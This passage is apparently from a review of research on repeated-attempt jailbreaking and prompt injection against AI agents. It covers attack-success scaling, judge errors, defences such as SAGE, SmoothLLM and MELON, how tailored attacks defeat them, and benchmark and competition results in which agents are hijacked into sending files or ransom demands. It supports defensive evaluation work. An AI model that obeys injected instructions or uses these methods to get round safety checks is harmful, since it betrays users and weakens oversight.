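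Judges also miss harmful answers. Among 96 labelled responses that neither judge had flagged, Biroli found three harmful ones. If that share held for all 3.8 million unflagged responses, the judges would have missed about 120,000 harmful answers, roughly four times as many as they caught. Three cases are too few for a precise estimate, but there could be enough misses to matter.

A judge that misses half of the harmful answers makes each request appear to need about twice as many attempts, which shifts the attack success curve sideways without changing its exponent. A judge that mistakes a harmless answer for a harmful one can make a request that never works appear to work eventually.

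The exponential curves from Halder and colleagues also relied on an automated judge, the small language model Mistral 7B. A constant false-alarm rate can't explain their result, because the same judge scored answers to the unchanged requests, and success on those followed a power law. But the judge may raise more false alarms on the strange answers that designed text sometimes provokes. Hand-labelling the flagged answers to the hardest requests would help to settle this.

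The choice of judge can change the fitted exponent as well as the success rate. With random rewording on Llama 3.1 8B, Feng and colleagues fitted a = 0.81 with one judge and a = 0.54 with the other. At large N, halving the failure rate takes 2.4 times as many attempts with the first judge and 3.6 times as many with the second.

### Forecasting the most dangerous query

ASR@N measures the success of an attacker who keeps trying for the same goal. When a single bad answer would be serious, a developer may also worry about millions of different queries, each sent once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a sample of queries to forecast how risky the riskiest query in a much larger collection will be.

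Their method uses extreme-value theory, which engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. The researchers measure the probability p that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it. Extending the line gives, for example, the score that one query in 100,000 should exceed.

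Most queries never produce the behaviour in a small test, so counting successes would give mostly zeros. For most of the misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues instead calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer from the model's token probabilities. This let them rank queries whose chances of producing that answer were far too small to measure by sampling.

One study used 100 to 1,000 queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances to forecast the success probability of the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a log-normal baseline was too low 72% of the time.

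This isn't evidence against Biroli's log-normal distribution. Biroli assumes that log p is normally distributed, whereas the baseline here assumes that log(−log p) is. The comparisons also differ, since Biroli compares separate harmful requests and Jones and colleagues compare many queries about the same substance.

In a more realistic test, they sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would have a probability above one half of producing such an answer. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about power-seeking and similar behaviour, where the queries weren't attacks.

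Jones and colleagues found that the total risk could be high even when no single query was likely to succeed. A developer who tests only whether any known prompt works reliably would miss that risk.

The forecasts assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries and that attackers don't adapt. The forecasts can also change noticeably with the test sample, because each line depends on only ten scores.

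### What an evaluator can extrapolate

An evaluator can reasonably forecast ASR@N over a tenfold increase in N if the requests, attack, model and judge stay the same. Results so far suggest errors of a few percentage points, which tend to understate the attacker's success, so the forecast is better treated as a low estimate of the risk than as an upper limit.

Beyond that range, the choice of curve matters more. Take the earlier example, where 25% of requests survive 100 attempts and the exponent is 0.37. The table compares a constant exponent with one that rises by 0.27 for each tenfold increase in attempts, about the rate that Biroli measured on Qwen2.5 7B:

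| Attempts | Failure rate, constant exponent | Failure rate, rising exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.7% | 7.8% |
| 10,000 | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 1.9% | 0.1% |

The two forecasts of the attacker's success never differ by much more than three percentage points, so either is good enough for estimating how many requests an attacker can get the model to answer. But at 100,000 attempts, their predicted failure rates differ by a factor of about 16. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model will keep refusing the most dangerous requests needs to report both forecasts.

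In the set-up behind this example, the measured failure rate at 1,000 attempts was 7.4%, which is closer to the rising curve. But that curve's rate of increase comes from a different model and attack, so this single result is weak evidence for it.

When the number of attempts is limited, spreading them over more requests often makes the forecast more accurate. With about 800 attempts, Feng and colleagues got an average error of 3.0 points from ten attempts at each of 80 requests, and 3.5 points from 20 attempts at each of 40. Five attempts at each of 159 requests did no better than the second plan, so each request still needs a few attempts. Checking the judge's flags by hand on the hardest requests before fitting anything also helps, because those requests determine the forecast at large N.

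A forecast based on random rewording is of little use for predicting the success of an adaptive attacker, who can raise the probability of success on each attempt instead of relying on luck. An evaluator also cannot apply an exponent from one model to another. Feng and colleagues left out the most expensive frontier models because of cost, and Biroli tested only small open models.

Newer models may be difficult to forecast. Franco's 17 successes on Claude Fable 5 are too few to show whether the failure rate would follow a power law or level off. Biroli had a similar problem with a second set of 200 requests. Under the strictest labels, 135 of the requests never succeeded in 1,950 attempts, and all three curves predicted the failure rate almost equally well.

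## Experiments on safety checks and redundancy

A safety check that relies on a language model can change its verdict from one attempt to the next, which gives an attacker a reason to try again. Redundant designs use several models or programs to do the same job, but these often fail on the same inputs.

### Checks that give a new verdict each time

One defence that takes little compute is to have a model judge each request before answering it. In SAGE, a published example, the model writes its judgement and its answer in a single response. The judgement is therefore sampled at random like the rest of the text, and an attacker can get a new one by resending the request. A separate classifier that only labels inputs as safe or harmful can return the same label every time for the same input.

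Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, tested both designs by making 100 attempts at each of 100 HarmBench requests, with one fixed attack prompt per request. On Gemma 2 9B, the self-check stopped 99.8% of attempts and the classifier, Llama Guard 3, stopped 95.6%. But at least one attempt succeeded on 12 of the 100 requests against the self-check and on 10 against the classifier.

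These figures imply about 20 successes in 10,000 attempts against the self-check, spread over 12 requests, and up to 440 against the classifier, all on 10 requests. Repetition gained the attacker little against the classifier because its mistakes were concentrated on so few requests. The difference between 12 and 10 requests is too small to show which defence is safer.

Many of the successes were also fairly harmless. In an earlier round on Gemma, the attacker got past the self-check on 15 requests, but only one produced specific, usable help. On Llama 3.1 8B, 24 of 67 did.

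To find out how much the attacker gained from new verdicts, Zhang and colleagues lowered the answering model's temperature from 1 to 0. This makes the answers less random as well, so they ran the same test with no defence for comparison. They also tested SelfDefend, which asks a separate model, always at temperature 0, whether the request is harmful. The table gives the number of requests, out of 100, on which at least one of 100 attempts succeeded:

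| Model | No defence (temperature 1 → 0) | SAGE (temperature 1 → 0) | SelfDefend (temperature 1 → 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 → 83 | 59 → 16 | 21 → 13 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 97 → 74 | 12 → 0 | 21 → 17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98 → 86 | 17 → 1 | 20 → 16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95 → 81 | 25 → 14 | 18 → 15 |

On Llama 3.1 8B, the number of successful requests fell by 73% with SAGE and by 14% with no defence. The fall was clearly larger with SAGE than with SelfDefend on the three smaller models. It was also larger on the 70B model, but that difference could be due to chance.

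The result follows partly from the test's design, because the answering model's temperature can't affect another model's verdict. Zhang and colleagues reply that the size of the effect was not predictable. After they subtracted the fall seen with no defence, the remaining fall with SAGE was 1.9 to 6.8 times the amount subtracted.

A third defence, LLM Self Defense, has the answering model do the check in a second call. It was less sensitive to temperature than SAGE on all three models the researchers tried it on. This suggests that the sensitivity comes mainly from combining the check and the answer in one response, rather than from letting a model check itself. LLM Self Defense was still weak, since the attacker succeeded on between 58 and 97 requests at temperature 1.

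Zhang and colleagues recommend a separate check with a fixed verdict. They didn't measure how much delay or computing power this would add, or how many harmless requests it would refuse. The refusals matter most for the comparison, because a classifier that blocked every request would have scored perfectly in their experiment.

Like a temperature of 0, a fixed verdict gives limited protection against an attacker who can reword the request. On Llama 3.1 8B, varying the wording instead of using a fixed prompt raised the number of requests on which the attacker succeeded against Llama Guard from 13 to 57. Against SAGE, the number rose only from 67 to 74, a difference that could be due to chance.

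The researchers also found a mistake in the first version of their experiment. They had combined a fixed prompt with temperature 0, so the 100 attempts at each request were nearly identical. Each response looked normal, so reading them would not have revealed the problem. They now recommend that anyone reporting a best-of-N result also count the distinct responses.

### Voting over altered copies of a prompt

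*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to use repetition as a defence. One of the best-known jailbreaks at the time was GCG, which automatically searches for a string of odd characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to it. In the paper's tests, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to the open model Vicuna and 51% of those to Llama 2, but changing 10% of the added characters could cut both rates to below 1%.

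SmoothLLM makes several copies of each prompt, changes random characters in each copy and sends them to the model. A judge labels each response as harmful or safe, and the system returns a response that agrees with the majority. With more than six copies, GCG's success rate fell below 1% on both models. Even two copies cut the rate on Vicuna from 98% to about 14%, partly because a tie counted as safe, so both responses had to be harmful for the attack to succeed.

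SmoothLLM was weaker against PAIR, an attack in which another model writes fluent prompts. It only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, although it cut the rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29. SmoothLLM also lowered Llama 2's accuracy on a common-sense test from 76.7% to 70.3% when it made 20 copies of each question and changed 5% of the characters in each copy. This setting required the system to generate 20 responses to each question.

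Robey and colleagues proved a guarantee for attacks that always fail once a certain number of their characters change. Fluent prompts don't meet this condition, because a role-play scenario with a few misspellings still means the same thing. To address this, *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces the character changes with rewording, such as paraphrases and summaries, and *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) proposes a probabilistic guarantee for the original method.

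Neither kind of vote lowered the average success rate of fluent attacks in a recent test. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) collected 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources, and tried them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The average success rate was 13.3% with no defence, 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 16.0% with the rewording method.

Four of the six models refused every prompt when undefended, so these averages depend mainly on the other two. With SmoothLLM, the attack success rate rose from 24% to 38% on Microsoft's Phi-4 and fell from 56% to 49% on IBM's Granite 4.1. The rise on Phi-4 is the largest of 30 such comparisons, each based on about 100 prompts, so it may be partly chance. The attackers in this test didn't know about the defences, and those who did would probably do at least as well.

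SmoothLLM could plausibly make attacks more likely to succeed, because its random character changes are much like the ones that best-of-N jailbreaking uses. When the harmful prompt is fluent, each altered copy gives the model another chance to comply, and only the vote prevents a single harmful response from reaching the attacker.

The attacker can also repeat the whole vote. Suppose SmoothLLM makes ten copies of a prompt, and each has an independent 20% chance of producing a harmful response. More than half of the responses will be harmful only 0.6% of the time. But if the system makes new random changes each time it receives the prompt, an attacker who submits it 100 times has a 47% chance of winning at least one vote.

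Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they tested the rewording method with five copies. It cut the success rate of a single attempt from 50% to 33% on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. But after 100 attempts, it reduced the number of requests on which the attacker succeeded by only two on Llama and four on Qwen. It worked much better on Gemma 2 9B, where it cut that number from 97 to 54. The test favoured the defence, because the defence's judge saw the plain request instead of the attacker's version.

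The newer method in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) has also been tested against an adaptive version of PAIR that targets the defended system. This is a harder test than using prompts written without the defence in mind.

### Redundant programs

Engineers have used voting for much longer in N-version programming, where separate teams write the same program and the system follows the majority. The method works best if the programs fail independently. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave one specification to 27 programmers and found that their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict.

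AI coding agents make extra versions of a program easy to produce, so Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with them in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. The task was to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed a set of 200 tests. They then ran those 48 on a million random inputs.

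At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The average overstates the benefit for a typical program, since more than half of the programs never failed. Much of the gain came from outvoting a few very bad programs. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, and the worst group of three failed on 419.

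Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared mixed groups with groups from one model. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. For each group, the researchers calculated how much voting would improve reliability if failures were independent, and then measured how much of that gain the group achieved:

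| Programs in the group | All from one model | From at least two models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 44% |
| 5 | 24% | 44% |

Mixing models helped much more than mixing languages or changing the instructions. But even with five programs, voting raised average reliability only from 88% to 91%. The most reliable pair of models, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-OSS, reached 97%, slightly below the 98% GPT-OSS achieved alone. A developer with one clearly better model may therefore gain nothing by adding weaker ones to the vote.

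Iyengar found a similar shortfall when a system draws answers to mathematics problems from two models instead of one. If Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B had failed independently, mixing them would have raised the success rate by 5 percentage points. The actual gain was 1.6 points, because both models tended to fail on the same problems.

### Why attackers can do worse than chance

An attacker who controls the input can search for inputs that make the programs fail together, which nobody did in these experiments. The joint failure rate on random inputs is therefore a lower bound on the rate an attacker can cause with the same set of possible inputs, since the attacker could always choose inputs at random.

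The missile program shows how large the difference can be. Most of the shared mistakes were in two of its 15 conditions, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points are almost in a line, that circle can be much larger than the smallest one that covers them.

Random inputs rarely expose this mistake. The worst groups of three failed on 419 inputs in a million, or about 0.04%. Someone who knew about the mistake and could choose the points might trigger it almost every time, and two faulty programs would then outvote a correct one. Some of these failures wouldn't change the launch decision, and an attacker may have little control over radar data, but has much more over a web page or an email.

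Nogueira and colleagues also found that failures overlapped more on difficult inputs. On ordinary tests, 66% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict, compared with 72% on edge cases such as the largest allowed input. They then read about 650 faulty programs and found that different patterns of failure often had the same cause. Two programs can therefore look fairly independent in testing and still share a flaw that an attacker could exploit.

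### Resampling until a checker accepts

In the coding experiment described earlier, Stroebl and colleagues also found that weaker models produced a larger share of programs that passed the basic tests but were wrong. One such program turned decimals into whole numbers and passed because the basic tests contained only whole numbers.

A system that submits the first program to pass can't have an accuracy higher than the share of passing programs that are correct. For some weaker models, that ceiling was below GPT-4o's accuracy with a single attempt, so no amount of resampling would let them match it. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison. When the penalty was high enough, it was better not to use the model at all.

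Iyengar later found that, across 17 models, the share of wrong programs that passed the tests rose with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna 7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues' finding about weaker models can also hold, because they measured the share of passing programs that were wrong.

Suppose, for illustration, that the weaker model is right 10% of the time, the stronger one is right 90% of the time, and every correct program passes. Out of 100 programs from the weaker model, 10 are correct and about 1.4 of the 90 wrong ones pass, so 12% of the accepted programs are wrong. Out of 100 from the stronger model, 90 are correct and about 3.1 of the 10 wrong ones pass. The stronger model's wrong programs are more likely to pass, but there are so few of them that only 3% of its accepted programs are wrong.

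Checking each answer several times helps in some cases. Iyengar used eight models as judges and compared one call to a random judge with the majority vote of nine calls. On difficult science questions, the extra calls raised the system's final success rate by up to 4.8 percentage points. On a set of mathematics problems they made almost no difference, because a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges.

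The argument about chosen inputs also applies to checkers. These error rates describe mistakes by models that were trying to solve the problem. An attacker who knows the tests can look for a harmful program that passes all of them, so the rate at which ordinary mistakes pass is not a safe estimate of the rate at which attacks will.

### Prolonged loops and retries under attack

An attacker can also make an agent take more steps by interfering with its decision to stop. Most agents decide for themselves whether a task is complete, based partly on pages and documents they have read. The attacks in *LoopTrap* use planted text to persuade the agent that there is more to do. Across eight agents, each built on a different model, the attacks raised the number of steps to 3.57 times normal on average and 25 times at most.

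Simpler attacks that didn't adjust their text to the agent still raised the number of steps to 2.33 times normal. Tasks with a clear test of completion, such as mathematics, were harder to prolong than open-ended ones. The experiment used simulated tools and measured wasted work, not harmful actions. A longer run could make harmful actions more likely if the agent reads more hostile content, but the study didn't test this.

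Retry policies are a simpler case, but no controlled test of a system's own retry policy under attack is known. In *AgentWorm*, the retries were part of the attack, and in the jailbreaking experiments, the researchers made the repeated attempts. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) comes closer. Its agents write small programs to do their tasks, and the system asks for a new program when one fails an automatic check before it runs. On a prompt-injection benchmark, agent calls needed 0.1 retries on average and never more than three, but the researchers didn't vary the retry limit to see how it affected the attacks.

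*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) is a theoretical analysis of attackers who retry after a block and can change both their wording and their apparent identity. With each retry, they get another chance and learn something about what the service blocks. Honest users also retry after a mistaken block, so a retry alone doesn't identify an attacker. In this analysis, a service loses much of its advantage unless it can link the attempts or require substantial resources for each one.

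Researchers could fairly easily test the effect of retries directly by running one agent several times on the same hostile and ordinary pages, changing only the retry limit and whether the loop retries errors, blocks or both. Comparing attack success with task completion would show whether the increases the retry formula predicts appear in a real system, where attempts may not be independent.

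## Repeated prompt injection against agents

Governments, AI companies and competition organisers have measured how often planted instructions take over an agent when the attacker gets many attempts. Their percentages are hard to compare because some are the share of attempts that succeed and others are ASR@N, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds.

### Five tasks, 25 attempts each

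In the January 2025 test described earlier, CAISI ran its five tasks in AgentDojo, a public test environment where agents handle simulated email, files, chat messages and travel bookings. The tasks for the hijacked agent ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to emailing the user's five largest files to an outsider, deleting the originals and sending a ransom demand.

With 25 attempts, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. It would have risen to nearly 100% if the tasks had been equally hard. For example, per-attempt success probabilities of 90% for three of the tasks, 15% for the fourth and 0.1% for the fifth would give these two averages. Most of the rise would come from the fourth task, because the first three have little room to improve and the fifth would need hundreds of attempts.

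An average success rate can also hide which tasks succeed. CAISI often got the agent to download and run a malicious program, which could enable many other attacks. Stealing large amounts of data worked less often but could do far more harm than a stray email.

### Anthropic's figures at 1, 10, 15 and 100 attempts

Anthropic publishes prompt-injection results in its system cards, the long documents that accompany its new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 used the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark. The security company Gray Swan built ART from attacks that people had submitted to a public contest, choosing those that worked on several models. These are the published rates for Opus 4.5:

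| Attempts | Published success rate | If every goal had a 4.7% chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The gap is small at 10 attempts and large at 100, as expected when goals differ in difficulty. Between 10 and 100 attempts, the failure rate fell from 66% to 37%. If it fell by the same proportion with another tenfold increase, about 21% of the goals would remain unachieved after 1,000 attempts, but two data points are too few for a reliable forecast.

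The card has one chart of ART results for indirect injections alone and another that also includes direct attacks and jailbreaks. Attack success rates were higher in the second chart, so a comparison between two models has to use the same chart for both.

Anthropic later dropped ART because its models had done so well on it for several releases that the scores no longer distinguished them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios:

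| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, if every scenario had the average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

For the two Claude models, the measured rates are fairly close to the prediction, but their scenarios may still vary in difficulty. At such low rates, 15 attempts may be too few to exhaust the easy scenarios, so this variation has little effect. The predictions are also rough because the one-attempt rates are rounded.

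Among models from other companies, Muse Spark had the lowest attack success rate, at 16.5% after 15 attempts. The rate for GPT-5.6 Luna, from the same family as Sol, was much higher, at 43.9%. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards but tested the others through their public services, which may have had some. It considers Gemini 3.1 Pro's result not comparable because contestants had attacked that model while creating the benchmark's attacks.

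The attacks, the scenarios and the number of attempts all changed between the 63% result for Opus 4.5 and the 2.0% result for Opus 5, so the drop does not measure progress. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is better evidence because both models were tested against the same attacks.

### Successful attempts and broken scenarios

Both cards also report tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves with experience. When Shade attacked Opus 4.5 with extended thinking in coding tasks, Anthropic measured a success rate of 0.3% after one attempt and 10.0% after 200. Against the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose from 17.7% to 70.0%.

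In the later coding test, Shade succeeded at least once in 13 of 40 scenarios (32.5%) against Opus 5 and in 23 of 40 against Opus 4.8. Shade had practised on these scenarios against earlier models before attacking Opus 5, and it had probably improved since 2025, so comparing the two cards doesn't show whether Opus 5 is easier to hijack than Opus 4.5.

For Opus 5, Anthropic gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. These results are with thinking turned on and no extra safeguards:

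| Type of task | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Scenarios broken if all were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | about 27 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | about 9 |
| Web browsing | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | about 41 |

In the computer-use tests, the agent operates a computer with a mouse and keyboard. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios, where the attack worked about 7.5% of the time.

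When Anthropic added a safeguard that inspects what the agent reads, the number of successful attempts fell from about 15 to 7. This halved the attacker's chance of success per attempt, but after 200 attempts the attacker had still broken one scenario, as it had without the safeguard. The safeguard would be more useful against an attacker with only a few tries.

In the coding tests, the same kind of safeguard cut the share of successful attempts on Claude Mythos 5 from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. The rise may well be due to chance, but it shows that the two measures can move in opposite directions.

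The web-browsing tests used attacks by professional testers, with ten attempts per scenario. None succeeded against Opus 5 with Anthropic's strongest safeguards, which check both what the agent reads and what it tries to do. However, ten attempts can miss a rare failure. If attacks in one scenario had a 1% chance of success per attempt, all ten would fail about 90% of the time.

Anthropic describes its adaptive tests as deliberately generous to the attacker. Real attackers usually don't know the exact setting in which an agent will read their text, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect.

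### A competition with 272,000 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a three-week public competition that Gray Swan ran with several AI companies and government institutes. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. An attempt usually counted as a success only if the agent took a specified harmful action and showed no sign of it in its final reply.

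The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at 0.5%, at least one attack worked against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%) over about 12,000 attempts. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at least one attack worked in all 37 scenarios over about 19,600 attempts.

ASR@N requires the same number of attempts at every goal, whereas participants in the competition could switch freely between models and scenarios. Suppose they make 100 attempts at an easy scenario, where half succeed, and 900 at a hard one, where none do. The overall success rate is 5%. If they split the 1,000 attempts evenly, it would be 25%, even though the model is the same and they still break only one of the two scenarios.

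Participants could also raise the success rate by submitting slight variations of an attack that had already worked, since each counted as another success. They could lower it by trying attacks without asking for a verdict, which added to the number of attempts but not to the successes.

The 35% for Opus 4.5 isn't an ASR@N either. Each scenario received about 320 attempts on average, but some probably received far more than others. If the attempts had been spread evenly and each had an independent 0.5% chance of success, attackers would have broken about 30 of the 37 scenarios.

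On every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. This is compatible with the earlier result that success slows down as the easy goals run out, because the competition counted repeated successes in the same scenario, while ASR@N counts each scenario only once. The curves for some models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, became steeper between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants had found a working strategy and were reusing it.

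The competition doesn't show how much an attacker gains by resending the same text, because the organisers counted identical attacks only once for each model and scenario. Some evidence comes from a later experiment in which the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the attacks worked again on the model they had originally worked on. Many of the others had probably succeeded partly by chance.

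The reruns also showed that attacks on strong models carry over to weaker ones. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker can therefore practise on one model and use the finished attack on another, and the company running the second model won't see the practice attempts.

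CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends competitions as a complement to fixed benchmarks, because real attackers keep looking for new methods and tailor them to the target.

### Luck and learning

Resending a fixed injection gives an attacker more chances at the same probability of success, and adapting the injection between attempts can also raise that probability. Most published results combine the two effects.

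*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) built a benchmark mostly from injections found on real websites between September 2025 and September 2026, and used 1,024 of its tasks to attack seven agents. The first attempt at each task used the original injection. After each failure, one model analysed what the agent had done and another rewrote the injection, up to a total of 64 attempts.

The researchers report no comparison run in which the attacker simply resent the original injection. Even so, applying the formula for one goal to the first-attempt rate gives an upper limit on what resending could achieve, because differences between tasks can only lower ASR@N:

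| Agent | Original injection, 1 attempt | Upper limit for resending it 64 times | Up to 64 adaptive attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 32% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93% | 94% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 85% | 95% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95% |

Adaptive attempts against GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2 succeeded far more often than resending the same injection could have, so rewriting it must have raised the probability of success. The 0.49% rate for GPT-5.5 is based on only five successes in 1,024 tasks, but even if the true rate were 1%, resending would have reached at most 47%.

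The result for Sonnet 5 is less clear. Luck alone probably doesn't explain its 31%, though it could, since 31% is well below the 73% limit. The original injections likely had almost no chance on most tasks, which would put the real effect of resending them far below 73%. A run that only resent the originals would settle the question.

For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the results after eight attempts are more useful than those after 64. After eight attempts, the attacker had succeeded on 79% of tasks, while resending could have reached about 28% at most.

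The seven agents were better at resisting harmful actions than manipulated answers. When the attacker only wanted to change what the agent told the user, the success rate was 41% on Sonnet 5 and 81% on GPT-5.5. When the attack had to change something in the application, such as a file or a message, the rates were 8% and 29%.

Chen and colleagues also put a small detector in front of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to block pages that appeared to contain injections. It blocked about 95% of the pages with the original injections, but had less effect on an attacker who kept adapting:

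| Attempts | Attack success without the detector | Attack success with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Up to 8 | 79% | 60% |
| Up to 64 | 94% | 84% |

The detector also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 98% to 91%. It still raised the attacker's average number of attempts from about 10 to 17, with each unsuccessful search counted as 64 attempts.

A separate test, with one attempt per page, measured how often agents followed injections that the same model could recognise. Claude Opus 5.5 followed at least part of an injection it had flagged elsewhere on 15.8% of pages, compared with 1.6% for GPT-6 Astra. This shows that a model can recognise an injection in one call and obey it in another. These rates aren't comparable with the first-attempt rates above, because this test counted partial obedience as following.

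CAISI has clearer evidence of learning. Its staff worked with the UK's AI Security Institute to develop new attacks on some of AgentDojo's office tasks, then tested them on office tasks they had set aside. The success rate rose from 11% with the strongest existing attack to 81% with the strongest new one. Luck during development wouldn't carry over to new tasks, so the new attacks must have been better. They also worked in the other three AgentDojo environments.

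### Attacks designed for a particular defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero, but attacks tailored to each defence raised the rate above 90% for most of them. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injections, the rate rose from 2% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks to 96% with tailored ones. The rate against PIGuard, a detector, was lower, at 71%.

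The number of attempts behind these rates varied. In one method, an attacker model made five attempts per session, using the feedback from each to write the next. It had 32 sessions for each goal, or 160 attempts, and the researchers also trained it on the results. They set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. A developer who limits attackers to ten attempts therefore can't use these rates as a measure of their risk.

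How much an attacker learns from a failed attempt depends on what the system reveals. Nasr and colleagues point out that an attacker who sees only success or failure cannot tell which failed attempts came close, so the search is essentially random. In their tests of detectors, the attacker also saw the detector's confidence score. Developers can therefore make adaptation harder by giving less detail when they block something, but the LEANGUARD tests showed that explanations also help honest agents recover.

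An attacker can also learn suddenly. Against a defence called Data Sentinel, the attacker did poorly at first, then found a few inputs that partly worked and quickly improved them. A forecast from the early attempts would have badly underestimated the final success rate. The power-law and Beta forecasts can't predict such a jump because they assume that each goal's probability of success stays fixed.

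Another defence, MELON, runs the agent twice, which gives the attacker a different way to benefit from randomness. In the second run, MELON replaces the user's task with a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON attributes it to an injection. An attack gets through when the agent follows the injected instruction in the first run but not in the second.

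An attacker who knew nothing about the MELON defence found injections with this property by chance, through an ordinary search, and succeeded 76% of the time. Full knowledge of the defence raised the rate to 95%.

The researchers also held a contest in which more than 500 people attacked the defences. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants together succeeded in all of them, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. A scenario counted as broken if anyone in the group succeeded, so this doesn't show that a typical person is better than the search.

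### Many successes from a few strategies

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined two automated red teams, which are programs that developers use to attack their own systems before release. The two programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, are models trained by trial and error to write prompt injections. Zorz reported on the study in November 2026 in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*.

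The researchers ran each program against the small open model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained copies of the model to resist each collection and tested them with three unfamiliar attacks. They did the same with Llama 3.1 8B, and used two training methods for each model. The table gives the number of test tasks, out of 40, on which the strongest of the three attacks succeeded:

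| Model and training method | Trained on PISmith's injections | Trained on RL-Hammer's injections |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 19 | 11 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation of clean runs | 5 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation of clean runs | 8 | 6 |

Training on PISmith's collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, which is only modest evidence that more attacks can make training worse. Only the first difference is large, and with 40 tasks even that could be chance. On Llama, the two collections were almost the same size (1,783 and 1,671), so those rows are little evidence of the effect of size. According to Zorz, the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them, so the rates don't represent ordinary use.

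The results show that a larger collection of successful attacks doesn't guarantee a stronger defence. He and colleagues think this is because a program that finds one working strategy tends to reuse it with different wording. Both programs include a reward or adjustment meant to encourage variety, but it measures differences in text, so RL-Hammer could satisfy it by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant sentences.

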